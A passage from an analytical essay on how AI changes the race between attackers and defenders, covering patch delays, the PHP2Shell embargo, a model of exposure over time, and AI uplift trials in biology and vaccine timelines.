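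| Repaired within 28 days | about 38 million | about 216 million | about 343 million |

The last row follows from the other two. Within 28 days, operators repaired about nine times as many instances in 2025 as in the first year, and a larger share of the total. In 2025 they repaired 59% more than the year before, but the number of instances grew by 78%. Some of the growth in instances may reflect more Qualys customers or more machines per customer, since the median organisation in Verizon's sample had only 45% more KEV entries. Capacity was therefore growing, but in 2025 it grew too slowly to keep up with the number of instances. runZero's *Beyond bugs* says that security teams had kept up with the growing load until the 2025 study period.

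However, the amount of patching done in the first week after detection has hardly changed. Zafran reports that 60% to 70% of KEV vulnerabilities were still open after seven days, regardless of the year, the number of vulnerabilities or the maturity of the organisation. Verizon's report suggests this may be a "speed of light" for patching, and Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, said that telling people to patch faster is no longer useful because they cannot do it, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

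A fixed wait explains the delays in the first week better than a shortage of staff time does, because organisations with few vulnerabilities did not repair a larger share of them. An operator that allows changes to its systems only on one weekend a month will leave most machines unpatched in the first week, whether it has two patches to install or 20. Later in the month, the number of vulnerabilities seems to matter more, because organisations with more of them had a larger share still open after 28 days. More staff, or AI doing their work, would help with the later delays but would do little about the wait for the monthly weekend.

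Dataminr's *What the 2026 Verizon DBIR Is Really Telling CISOs* attributes the decline instead to operators choosing the wrong things to patch, and Empirical Security's *The DBIR Confirms the New Bottleneck in Security* also identifies prioritisation as the bottleneck. Sixteen KEV entries a year seems manageable, and an operator that spent less time on flaws nobody exploits might finish more of them. But this explanation depends on staff time being scarce, since the order of the work would hardly matter if there were time to do it all. Prioritising well has also not been enough. Abbasi found that operators patched 63.7 million instances before the flaws entered the KEV catalogue in 2025, 30% more than a year earlier, yet these made up only 12.1% of the total, down from 16.6%.

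Most of this happened before AI began finding vulnerabilities in large numbers, and Verizon advises security teams to prepare for an influx of patches. An AI system that finds more flaws doesn't directly help an operator in this position, and each resulting patch adds to the operator's work.

### Old systems, and systems that update themselves

Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that most companies are much less prepared than people assume when they discuss AI and security. It calls companies with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge organizations". Its evidence includes a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

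Neglecting security may have made financial sense because there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals had time to attack. Most companies escaped, and managers who got through a year without an attack saw no reason to raise the budget. This reasoning fails if AI lets criminals attack many more targets. Murphy and Stone expect that many companies will invest only after an attack has done substantial damage.

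Failing to install patches can be expensive. WannaCry, which infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and cost more than $4 billion, used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

But an operator can sometimes be well patched without its own security staff. A shop with no policy on updates may have phones, browsers and a hosted sales system that update themselves, so the UK's 32% probably overstates how many businesses patch late. Murphy and Stone accept that spending by companies such as Apple and Google also protects people who use Apple's devices or run services on Google's computers. Reclaim Hosting's quick response to PHP2Shell likewise protected customers with no technical knowledge.

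AI that helps a software maker find and repair flaws protects such customers almost immediately, because the repair doesn't have to wait for them. Murphy and Stone reply that many of these customers also run in-house software and unusual systems, which nobody else will patch. Automatic updates can also go wrong. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, the kind of failure that operators test patches to avoid.

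Customers also remain responsible for their own passwords and settings. Verizon looked at the cloud accounts of companies that supply services and software to others, and found that only 23% had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication. Suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions found. These repairs need no patch and seldom require stopping a machine, so the delay more likely comes from a shortage of staff time or from nobody having decided that the repairs matter.

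### Noticing an attack

An operator that hasn't patched in time can still limit the damage by noticing the intruder. This requires monitoring that covers every machine and staff to read the alerts.

Suppose a company's security tools raise 600 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take 100 hours, but four analysts working eight hours each have only 32, enough for 192 alerts. If three alerts a day come from real attacks and the analysts choose which to check at random, they will miss about two on average. An AI system that cut the time per alert to one minute would relieve this shortage of staff time, because the analysts could check every alert in ten hours.

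The same AI would not help with a machine that sends no alerts. Resilient Cyber's *The DBIR’s Exploitation Era* says that devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, often lack the monitoring that ordinary computers have, and attackers have learned to target them partly for that reason. GovExec (2025) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security complained of inadequate "operational visibility" after a breach that led it to dismiss staff in 2025. The intruders had probably used a widely reported flaw in Citrix's remote-access software. At Equifax, nobody identified the unusual traffic until 76 days after the attack began.

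Trained people are also scarce. Murphy and Stone quote Lohn's finding that every industry has a major shortfall of security professionals, and that small organisations, which often include providers of critical infrastructure, are also short of money for defence. The hiring shortfall doesn't measure how many alerts go unread, though, and a company with enough analysts may still have no one on duty at night. The agents in the PaperCut campaign sometimes took control of a whole network within minutes, so an analyst who arrives at 9 a.m. could be too late for an attack that began at 3 a.m.

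AI can monitor systems around the clock, but someone still has to decide whether to disconnect a server that may be under attack. If the alert is false, disconnecting the server causes an unnecessary outage. A company could let the AI disconnect employees' laptops automatically but require a person's approval for the payment system. How quickly the company responded would then depend on what it had authorised beforehand as well as on how well the AI detected attacks.

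### Machines that cannot stop

Some equipment is hard to patch even when everybody agrees it needs patching. A factory controller may run day and night and stop only for planned maintenance, and a hospital can't restart a scanner while a patient is inside. A bigger security team would not make either machine available sooner. The hospital may also have to wait for the manufacturer to approve a patch for that model of scanner. Such equipment can also stay in use long after the software maker has stopped issuing patches for it.

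Breach statistics don't show clearly how much equipment that operators can't patch matters. In Verizon's data, 38% of breaches in manufacturing and 20% in healthcare began with an exploited vulnerability, compared with 31% overall. If attackers mainly got in through unpatchable equipment, healthcare's share would probably be higher. But the figures don't separate scanners and factory controllers from office computers, and Verizon warns that differences between industries partly reflect reporting rules. An attacker may also stop production by encrypting a factory's office computers without touching a controller.

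Operators can protect such equipment without changing it. Pinto recommends dividing a network into separate parts, so that an intruder who gets into an office computer can't reach everything else. REFN avoids the restart by using a network filter to block the traffic an attack needs before it reaches the device. It was designed to provide protection in under a day. An AI system that writes reliable filters could help a hospital more than one that writes patches, because the hospital could use the filter while the scanner was running. The filter needs testing, because blocking a scanner's normal traffic could interrupt treatment just as a restart would.

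### Rationing repairs

In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (BOD 26-04) to focus civilian federal agencies' scarce patching effort where it matters most. According to CISA (2026), the directive requires quick repair of high-risk vulnerabilities and defers action on the rest.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four questions that decide the deadline:

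- Can outsiders reach the machine?
- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

Agencies have three days to repair a vulnerability that meets all four criteria. They have up to 60 days for others, and can leave the least urgent until the machine's next major upgrade. An agency can change the deadline by changing which criteria a vulnerability meets, for example by taking a machine off the internet.

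At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the group to be repaired within three days and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA expects the directive to free staff time for the urgent vulnerabilities, but it will do so only at agencies where staff had been spending time on the ones that can wait.

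The urgent cases also take more work than before, because the agency must check in each one whether an attacker has already got in. In its guidance, CISA allows 72 hours from when a flaw enters the KEV catalogue to the final report, and tells staff to collect evidence before they patch, because a restart can destroy it. If the same few people investigate and patch, the two jobs compete for their time.

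Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, said on LinkedIn that he expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the deadlines as close to unrealistic. It adds that agencies may lack the information to answer the four questions, and that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch or that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. On 17 October, PHP2Shell had no patch, and attackers were already exploiting it although CISA had not yet listed it.

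Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines, so there are no results yet. They got some practice with PHP2Shell, which CISA ordered them to address by 29 October, eight days after the patch came out (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

### What AI can take over

Operators could have automated some of their work long before recent AI. Murphy and Stone point out that standard server management software keeps a register of machines and would not have omitted the one that Equifax's employees missed. AI is more useful where records are incomplete or contradictory, although even OpenAI had to improve its records to help its agents find each system's owner.

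AI could also help answer CISA's four questions, which would save staff time and might reduce the number of urgent repairs. In particular, an agency could use AI to test, rather than guess, whether an attacker can automate an exploit. This would be a defensive use of the ability to build exploits.

Testing and installation are already highly automated at companies that write and run their own software. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) describes how such companies release a patch to a small group of users first, so that a fault affects few people. It cites research on Finnish software companies in which the more automated ones deployed faster and more reliably, while a lack of performance or acceptance tests slowed others. AI could write some of the missing tests. The paper proposes that AI also prepare each installation, assess its risks and monitor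 the result, but says people are still responsible for carrying out the installation and reversing it if it fails.

A hospital that bought its software may have no such automation, and its supplier may not allow it to change anything. A hospital that used AI for every technical step would still have to wait for permission. Suppose it takes 30 days to install a patch, with 9 spent finding machines, testing, installing and checking, and 21 spent waiting for the monthly maintenance period. AI that did the technical work ten times as fast would cut the total to 21.9 days. Weekly maintenance that cut the wait to 5 days would reduce the total to 14 days without AI. Doing both would reduce it to 5.9 days. The clinics would have to agree to the more frequent interruptions, and they might be more willing if AI testing made patches less likely to break the appointment system.

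## The race between exploitation and patch installation

A hospital that needs 30 days to install a patch is in danger only if attackers have a working exploit before the 30 days are over. Faster attackers can therefore leave it worse off even if it patches as quickly as before. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) modelled this race using records of how long patches and exploits took.

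Their model starts on the day a vulnerability becomes public. A system is exposed if it lacks the patch and an exploit exists, so:

exposure on day t = share of systems unpatched × chance that an exploit exists

### Three curves

| Event | Chance that it has happened after t days | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers have written a patch | 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^k) | k = 0.57, λ = 18.2 days | Half within about 10 days, but 29 days on average |
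| An operator has installed an available patch | 1 − e^(−βt) | β = 1/144 per day | Half within 100 days |
| An exploit exists | A t^a e^(−bt) | A = 0.135, a = 0.349, b = 0.00079 | 14% after 1 day, 62% after 100 days |

The patch-writing curve is a Weibull distribution. Its shape parameter k is below 1, so a patch that doesn't appear early tends to take a long time. The installation curve is exponential, so an unpatched system is equally likely to get the patch on any given day. The exploit curve is a capped power law fitted to ExploitDB, a public archive of exploits. It peaks at about 80% after 442 days and then falls, even though existing exploits don't disappear, so it is usable only for roughly the first year.

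An operator can't install a patch before somebody has written it, so the two delays add up. If f(u) is the probability density of a patch appearing on day u, then:

share unpatched = e^(−(t/λ)^k) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) e^(−β(t − u)) du

The first term covers cases in which no patch exists yet. The integral covers patches released on day u that the operator still hasn't installed t − u days later.

Exposure peaks at 41% on day 55, when about 78% of systems are unpatched and the chance that an exploit exists is about 52%. It then falls because operators install patches faster than new exploits appear. After a year, 8.5% of systems are still exposed.

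### What each improvement changes

Putting faster work into the formulas gives these exposures on day 100.

| Improvement by defenders | Exploits written at the old speed | Exploits written instantly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 60% |
| Patches written instantly | 31% | 50% |
| Patches installed five times faster | 10% | 15% |
| Both | 2% | 3% |

The right-hand column is easy to check when patches are also written instantly. An exploit and a patch then always exist, so exposure is the share of operators who haven't installed the patch, e^(−βt). With an average installation delay of 144 days, that share on day 100 is e^(−100/144), or 50%. Installing patches five times faster cuts the average delay to 28.8 days and the share to e^(−100/28.8), or 3%.

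Instant patch writing lowers the original 37% by only 6 percentage points, while instant exploits raise it by 23 and faster installation lowers it by about 28. In practice, patch writing matters even less than this, because the model covers only the 22% of patches that came out after the vulnerability was public. In the other 78% of cases, the patch was ready beforehand.

CSET's summary of the work says that installing patches five times faster would reduce the number of exposed computers on day 100 by 400 percent, but a reduction can't exceed 100 percent. The formulas give a fall from about 37% to about 10%, so the summary's figure probably means that about a quarter as many computers would be exposed.

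The table also shows that attackers gain less from faster exploits when operators install patches quickly. Instant exploits add 23 points of exposure when operators are slow, but only about 6 when they install patches five times faster. A test of an AI system's skill at writing exploits would give the same score in both cases.

But day 100 is a late date for measuring exposure. On day 7, exposure is 26% at the old speeds, and either instant patch writing or fivefold faster installation lowers it by only about one percentage point. Instant exploits raise it to 99%. Faster installation is the most valuable improvement over months, but it would barely hinder an attacker who needs only the first week.

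Lohn and Jackson's model of phishing emails also shows that each side's success depends on what the other does. Each additional email makes it more likely that somebody clicks, but also that somebody raises the alarm. With human writing of ordinary quality, an attacker does best by sending 26 emails and has a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed. If AI writes each email as well as a person who has researched the victim, the best number falls to nine and the chance rises to 84%. A detector that catches a quarter of these emails lowers the best number to two and the chance to 28%. A person could write two or nine emails by hand, so automatic writing adds little against a company that attackers already target individually. It helps more against the many small companies that attackers previously had no time to target this way.

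### How quickly attacks now begin

The model's exploit data predate 2022, and attackers have become faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean time to exploit of 63 days for 2018. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* estimates the latest mean at −7 days.

The mean is negative because it counts days from the release of a patch, and attacks on zero-days come before that. A few long-running secret attacks can pull the mean below zero even if most of the flaws are first exploited after the patch. For example, if attackers first used five flaws 60 and 5 days before the patch and 2, 8 and 20 days after it, the mean would be −7 days but the median would be 2 days. The mean also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited.

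In more recent data, from the third quarter of 2026, the security company Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws in an average of three days. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the share in its title from Rapid7's report, and that share implies a median of less than a week. In Lohn and Jackson's curve, only about a third of the exploits that ever appear exist by day 7. Rapid7 counts attacks, while the curve counts exploits in an archive, but the figures suggest that the "instant" column is now closer to reality than the other one.

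AI may not be the main reason attackers exploit flaws so quickly. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked. That figure is probably too low, because investigators could easily miss an attacker who used AI to write an exploit beforehand, but people were running most attacks.

Installation has changed too. For flaws in the KEV catalogue, Qualys's customers repaired half of all instances within nine days in 2025, far faster than the model's 100 days. At that pace, 12% of instances would have been open after 28 days, but 35% were. An exponential curve can't fit both the fast start and the slow finish. For flaws that operators know to be urgent, the model therefore overstates exposure in the first weeks, but replacing its 100 days with nine would make it understate exposure later. The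 late repairs matter because attackers have continued to exploit older flaws, as Sultan (2026) notes in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*.

### From a patch or a rumour to an exploit

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and the PaperCut attacker's AI agents used that information to build an exploit within hours. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, November 2026) describes an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input. Publishing a patch protects those who install it but helps attackers against everyone else, so operators who used to have weeks to install one may now have hours.

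Sometimes attackers don't need the patch either. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. He had his AI agents find an exploit when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about, and he could have used it long before the public patch. A rough description saves an agent most of the search because the agent can concentrate on one part of the program.

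This is one expert's experience with software he knows well, and a stranger with the same hint might have taken much longer. But discovery this fast is a serious problem for embargoes, the periods in which finders, developers and large operators keep a flaw secret while they prepare. The programmer Simon Willison commented that the speed seemed incompatible with how open-source projects now run embargoes. A reader of Schneier's blog lists some of Madhavapeddy's proposals, including developing fixes in private, releasing software continuously, and having the networks in front of websites block attacks until the sites are patched.

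### PHP2Shell in October 2026

The PHP2Shell embargo broke down in public, so the race can be followed almost hour by hour. InfoQ reports that Amazon recorded the first known exploitation attempt. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes what reached the decoy servers of OffSeq, a security company. These servers record attacks but cannot be taken over.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaw |
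| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers circulate online |
| 20 October, 21:57 | The first suspicious request reaches OffSeq's decoys |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the patch |
| 21 October, 16:21 | A different kind of attempt, using PHP's upload tracking, reaches the decoys |

Somebody was therefore sending requests that resembled an exploit about seven hours after the rumour started and 16 hours before the patch. The model cannot represent this, because in it nobody has an exploit before the vulnerability becomes public.

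According to Greig, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies kept circulating after it was deleted. The PHP Foundation said the video sped up other people's attempts, but it checked several of the exploits being shared that evening and found that none worked. Madhavapeddy's agents succeeded with less information, so whether a hint is enough probably depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit.

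Defenders heard the same rumours but could do less with them. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), an advisory from the European Union's cybersecurity service, told organisations to prepare to patch and to consider disconnecting their PHP applications from the internet, but it had no technical details beyond a severity score. Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026) reports that Chainguard's chief executive cited reports of attacks to defend publishing the fix early, and argues that those reports do not hold up. Amazon's record of attempted attacks is evidence against Barnes, but it does not show that any succeeded.

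Confirmed break-ins were slow to appear. On 23 October, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported attempts by criminals who run a network of hijacked devices. Researchers had also shown a way past ASLR, a protection that places a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses, but nobody had yet confirmed a successful attack. A few days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported the first successes. Around the same time, the security researcher Adrian Sanabria wrote that the public exploits seemed not to work, and that Calif and Trail of Bits had kept theirs private. He also cited research suggesting that public exploit code is a poor guide to what criminals have, which the later break-ins by hackers linked to China support.

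In the model's terms, most servers were unpatched on 21 October but very few attackers had an exploit, so the product was small. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of known victims isn't enough to show that it did, because operators who patched overnight or took their sites offline reduced the share of exposed servers, and the difficulty of the exploit reduced the number of attackers who could attack them. If an AI system had written a reliable exploit for anyone who asked on the evening of 20 October, the same patching effort would have come too late for many operators.

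PHP also shows the limits of faster installation. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that its developers no longer support. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. If half never do, and exploits and patches are both written instantly, exposure on day 100 is 75% at the model's ordinary installation speed and 52% at five times that speed. If every system eventually got a patch, the same speedup would cut exposure from 50% to 3%.

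Another PHP flaw, by contrast, became public before it had a patch. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the disclosure came two days after the PHP2Shell patches. The updates expected to repair the flaw came on 19 November, 27 days after it became public. In the model, about 70% of late patches are ready by that point. Until the updates came, even the best-run operator had no patch to install, so faster patch writing would have helped more than anything an operator could do.

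### Whether vulnerabilities run out

Each discovery in released software starts another race, so it matters how many discoveries are still to come. Lohn and Jackson assume that a searcher finds the easy flaws first and then slows down:

discoveries per week in week t = C t^(−α)

C is roughly the number found in the first week, and α measures how quickly the remaining flaws get harder for that searcher to find. Between week 1 and week T, the searcher finds a total of:

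C / (1 − α) × (T^(1 − α) − 1)

This total keeps growing for as long as the search goes on if α is below 1, but approaches a limit if α is above 1, so the searcher eventually finds almost nothing new. Simple fuzzers had an α between 2 and 4. People who reported flaws to bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding them, had an α of about 0.4 as a group. The table applies the formula to both, and to two imagined AI systems.

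| Searcher | C | α | Found in one year | Found in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer | 85.5 | 3 | 43 | 43 |
| Human bounty hunters | 6 | 0.4 | about 100 | about 420 |
| AI that does ten years of the hunters' searching in one | – | 0.4 | about 420 | about 1,700 |
| AI that is better at finding hard flaws | 6 | 0.04 | about 270 | about 2,500 |

Ten times as much searching finds only about four times as many flaws, because each new one is harder to find. The AI that searches faster has found more flaws after a year, but the one that is better at finding hard flaws overtakes it later.

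CSET concludes that developers should try to make the search for flaws faster but not more creative. A fast search can find most of the flaws it will ever find before the software is released, whereas a creative one keeps finding flaws for years in software that people already use. But this advice only works if attackers also give up creative tools. Otherwise, they would find the hard flaws and nobody would repair them.

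The values of α are also only loosely comparable. The fuzzer's totals come from one video-processing program, while bounty hunters work on many products whose code keeps changing. Some of their steady success may come from new code and new participants rather than creativity. Lohn and Jackson accept that no program contains infinitely many flaws, so an α below 1 can't hold forever.

PHP's recent history fits a low α, though it doesn't prove one. The PHP Foundation had the code scanned with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in 2026, yet Calif's audit, which began on 30 July, produced the takeover within two weeks. The security team published 15 vulnerabilities between July and mid-October, and Arghire counts seven critical ones in the November release. But one of those seven was the incomplete repair of PHP2Shell, and far more people were looking at PHP by then. Measuring α would require searching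 the same unchanged code repeatedly with the same tools and effort.

### When two searchers find the same flaw

The number of flaws defenders take away from attackers depends on whether each side searches a small part of the code (sparse search) or nearly all of it (dense search).

Whittaker writes that the PHP2Shell flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade when Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day in August 2026, and that the security firm Wiz reported another way of exploiting it 13 days later. A rediscovery rate averaged over that period would have been close to zero and badly underestimated the danger in August. When a new AI model becomes available to many people at once, they may all find the same old flaws within days, which makes the usual 90 days of secrecy riskier.

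These searchers were not a representative sample, though. Calif was working under an OpenAI programme, so the two probably used similar tools. An attacker who used a different model, or deliberately searched where defenders had not, would have found fewer of the same flaws.

The overlap between two searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws are left, the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws in a program, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which puts the total at about 100. Together the teams have found 80, leaving about 20. If both teams use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the true number left will be higher than 20. A large overlap between them is therefore weak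 evidence that few flaws are left.

### Old software and the long run

The case for searching thoroughly for flaws is strongest before software is released. If developers find and fix a flaw by then, operators have no patch to install and attackers have none to study. If this became normal, attackers would find few flaws in new programs, however good their AI was. This holds only if developers search at least as thoroughly as attackers do and fix what they find, and if AI-written code doesn't add flaws faster than AI can remove them.

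Software already in use benefits later from defenders' discoveries and may first become more dangerous. Suppose defenders publish one serious flaw a week that affects a certain machine, and its owner takes 144 days on average to install each patch. By Little's law, the machine has about 21 public, unpatched flaws at any time. If AI triples the rate of discovery, that number rises to about 62. Installing patches five times faster would then reduce it to about 12. These totals are too high for software whose updates come in bundles, since an owner who installs the latest PHP release gets all the earlier repairs with it. Still, until owners install patches faster, defenders' discoveries give attackers more known flaws to exploit.

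Some machines will never receive a patch. OffSeq lists every PHP version from 5.4.0 onwards as affected, but the official patches begin at 8.2. Sanabria adds that PHP runs inside old routers, storage devices and company appliances, and that many of their owners may not know it is there. Attackers can use AI to search this old code for flaws, and nobody will repair the ones they find. If owners replaced a tenth of the remaining old machines each year, 35% would still be in use after ten years. Keeping these machines off untrusted networks is quicker than replacing them, and Sanabria considers those already isolated to be at low risk from PHP2Shell.

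## The same question in biology: biological threats and medical countermeasures

Keeping a vulnerable machine off the network resembles quarantine, and most of the other stages also have counterparts in biology. Someone who wants to cause disease needs knowledge, practical laboratory skill, materials and a means of delivery. The defenders include health agencies, researchers, drug companies and regulators. They have to detect an outbreak, design a countermeasure such as a vaccine or drug, test it in people, approve it, manufacture it and distribute it. Both sides use biological knowledge, and AI models have become very good at answering questions about it.

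According to the University of Cambridge, how much this helps an attacker depends on the stage of the work and on what the attacker can already do. The university calls the move from design to the physical world a "significant pinch point".

### The dispute over laboratory skill

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score would be a good guide to uplift if attackers mainly lacked knowledge, but laboratory work also needs tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words.

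Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, thinks tacit knowledge and the difficulty of fitting all the stages together have been the main obstacles to making biological weapons. In one of her examples, from the Soviet weapons programme, a Russian institute designed a weapon and sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory elsewhere. The factory's staff could not produce it until the designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years, making five in all. Some know-how is held by a team as a whole, so no single recruit can bring it. Covert programmes also tend to organise themselves to avoid detection, which makes learning harder.

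Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They distinguish routine skills from expert judgement. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, but needs years to learn how to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so routine skills are common. Jia and colleagues believe the simplest kinds of misuse would require only routine skills.

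The two accounts partly concern different attackers. The Soviet state wanted a weapon it could produce in a factory, so its experience is less informative about somebody attempting something much smaller. But even a small group has to complete every stage.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether AI could supply the missing skill. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet but no AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

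For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that modelled work with viruses. They had safety training but no other teaching, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
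| Rate the researchers had assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The differences in the first and last rows are not statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it, but a much larger effect is unlikely. Participants with AI did get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

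The results partly support each side of the dispute. More than half of the novices without AI completed the easiest core task, which experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Very few completed all three core tasks.

AI helped novices far more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of such tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because accuracy on computer tasks and success in a laboratory are different measures, but the gap suggests that AI relieved the novices' shortage of knowledge much more than their shortage of skill.

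*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published in November 2026, complicates that conclusion. It examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one core task, which began with a planning step that needed no laboratory skill. The original analysis had counted 56 participants as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used a wrong one, often after bad advice from the AI. Only 29 of the 77 participants had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

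About 38% of the group therefore got through planning, and 41% of those got through the practical work. If AI had given all 77 a sound plan and the practical success rate had stayed the same, about 32 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, and 17 of the 77 never requested any materials. But a lack of knowledge was still holding many novices back, even with AI. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift, and practical skill might then be the next limit.

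The trial could also have understated AI's help in other ways. Four in ten participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and people with some university training in biology might ask better questions than the novices did. The leading models also changed quickly during the trial. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), counts four major releases in that time.

In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy anything, and worked on separate tasks without combining them. Kaelber (2026) argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI does not let anyone manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly argues that export controls force covert programmes to buy from many sources and then struggle with equipment and materials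 that do not work well together. Better advice about using materials has little value to an attacker who can't get them.

The trial also measured uplift for only one side. A vaccine company already employs people with the skills the novices lacked, so the same help would add almost nothing, and measuring the company's uplift would require a different trial.

### Moderna's calendar

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make one of the virus's proteins. Moderna and US government researchers designed the vaccine within days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The start date in the table comes from *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, and the trial dates come from two other scientific reviews, *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19* and *SARS-CoV-2*.

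| Event in 2020 | Date | Days since design |
|---|---|---|
| Design settled | Mid-January | 0 |
| First trial in people begins | 16 March | about 60 |
| Second-phase trial begins | 29 May | about 135 |
| Final trial begins | 27 July | about 195 |
| US authorisation | 18 December | about 340 |

If design took five days, an AI system that did it instantly would have shortened the whole process by about 1.5%. Even five days matter in an epidemic, because if cases were doubling every week, vaccination would begin when the outbreak was about 40% smaller. But saving five days in trials or manufacture would help just as much, and there were far more days to save in those stages.

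The longest interval, 144 days, ran from the start of the final trial to authorisation. The trial was to give 30,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo, in two doses 28 days apart. Researchers then had to wait for enough people to catch the disease to compare infections in the two groups. If one unvaccinated person in 100 fell ill every two months, a placebo group of 15,000 would produce 150 cases in two months, and a group of 30,000 would produce them in one. More volunteers can therefore shorten the wait, but a better computer model of the vaccine doesn't change how quickly people fall ill.

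The approval stage was already short. Bancel (2020) says in *Moderna’s mRNA Vaccine Against COVID-19 Receives FDA Emergency Use Authorization* that the US regulator had allowed emergency use of the vaccine but had not approved or licensed it.

After the FDA authorised Moderna's COVID vaccine, manufacture and distribution became the constraint. The US government had ordered 200 million doses, and Moderna (2020) expected to deliver about 20 million by the end of December, enough to give two doses to 10 million people, roughly 3% of the population. Officials planned to ship 5.9 million doses in the following week, according to CIDRAP's *FDA authorizes Moderna COVID vaccine for emergency use*.

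Faster design would have saved little time, but a better design could have eased constraints at later stages. A vaccine that worked after one dose would have removed the 28-day gap from the trial and protected twice as many people with the same supply. An AI system that produced such a design would have helped a great deal, even if it took weeks longer.

### The 100 Days Mission

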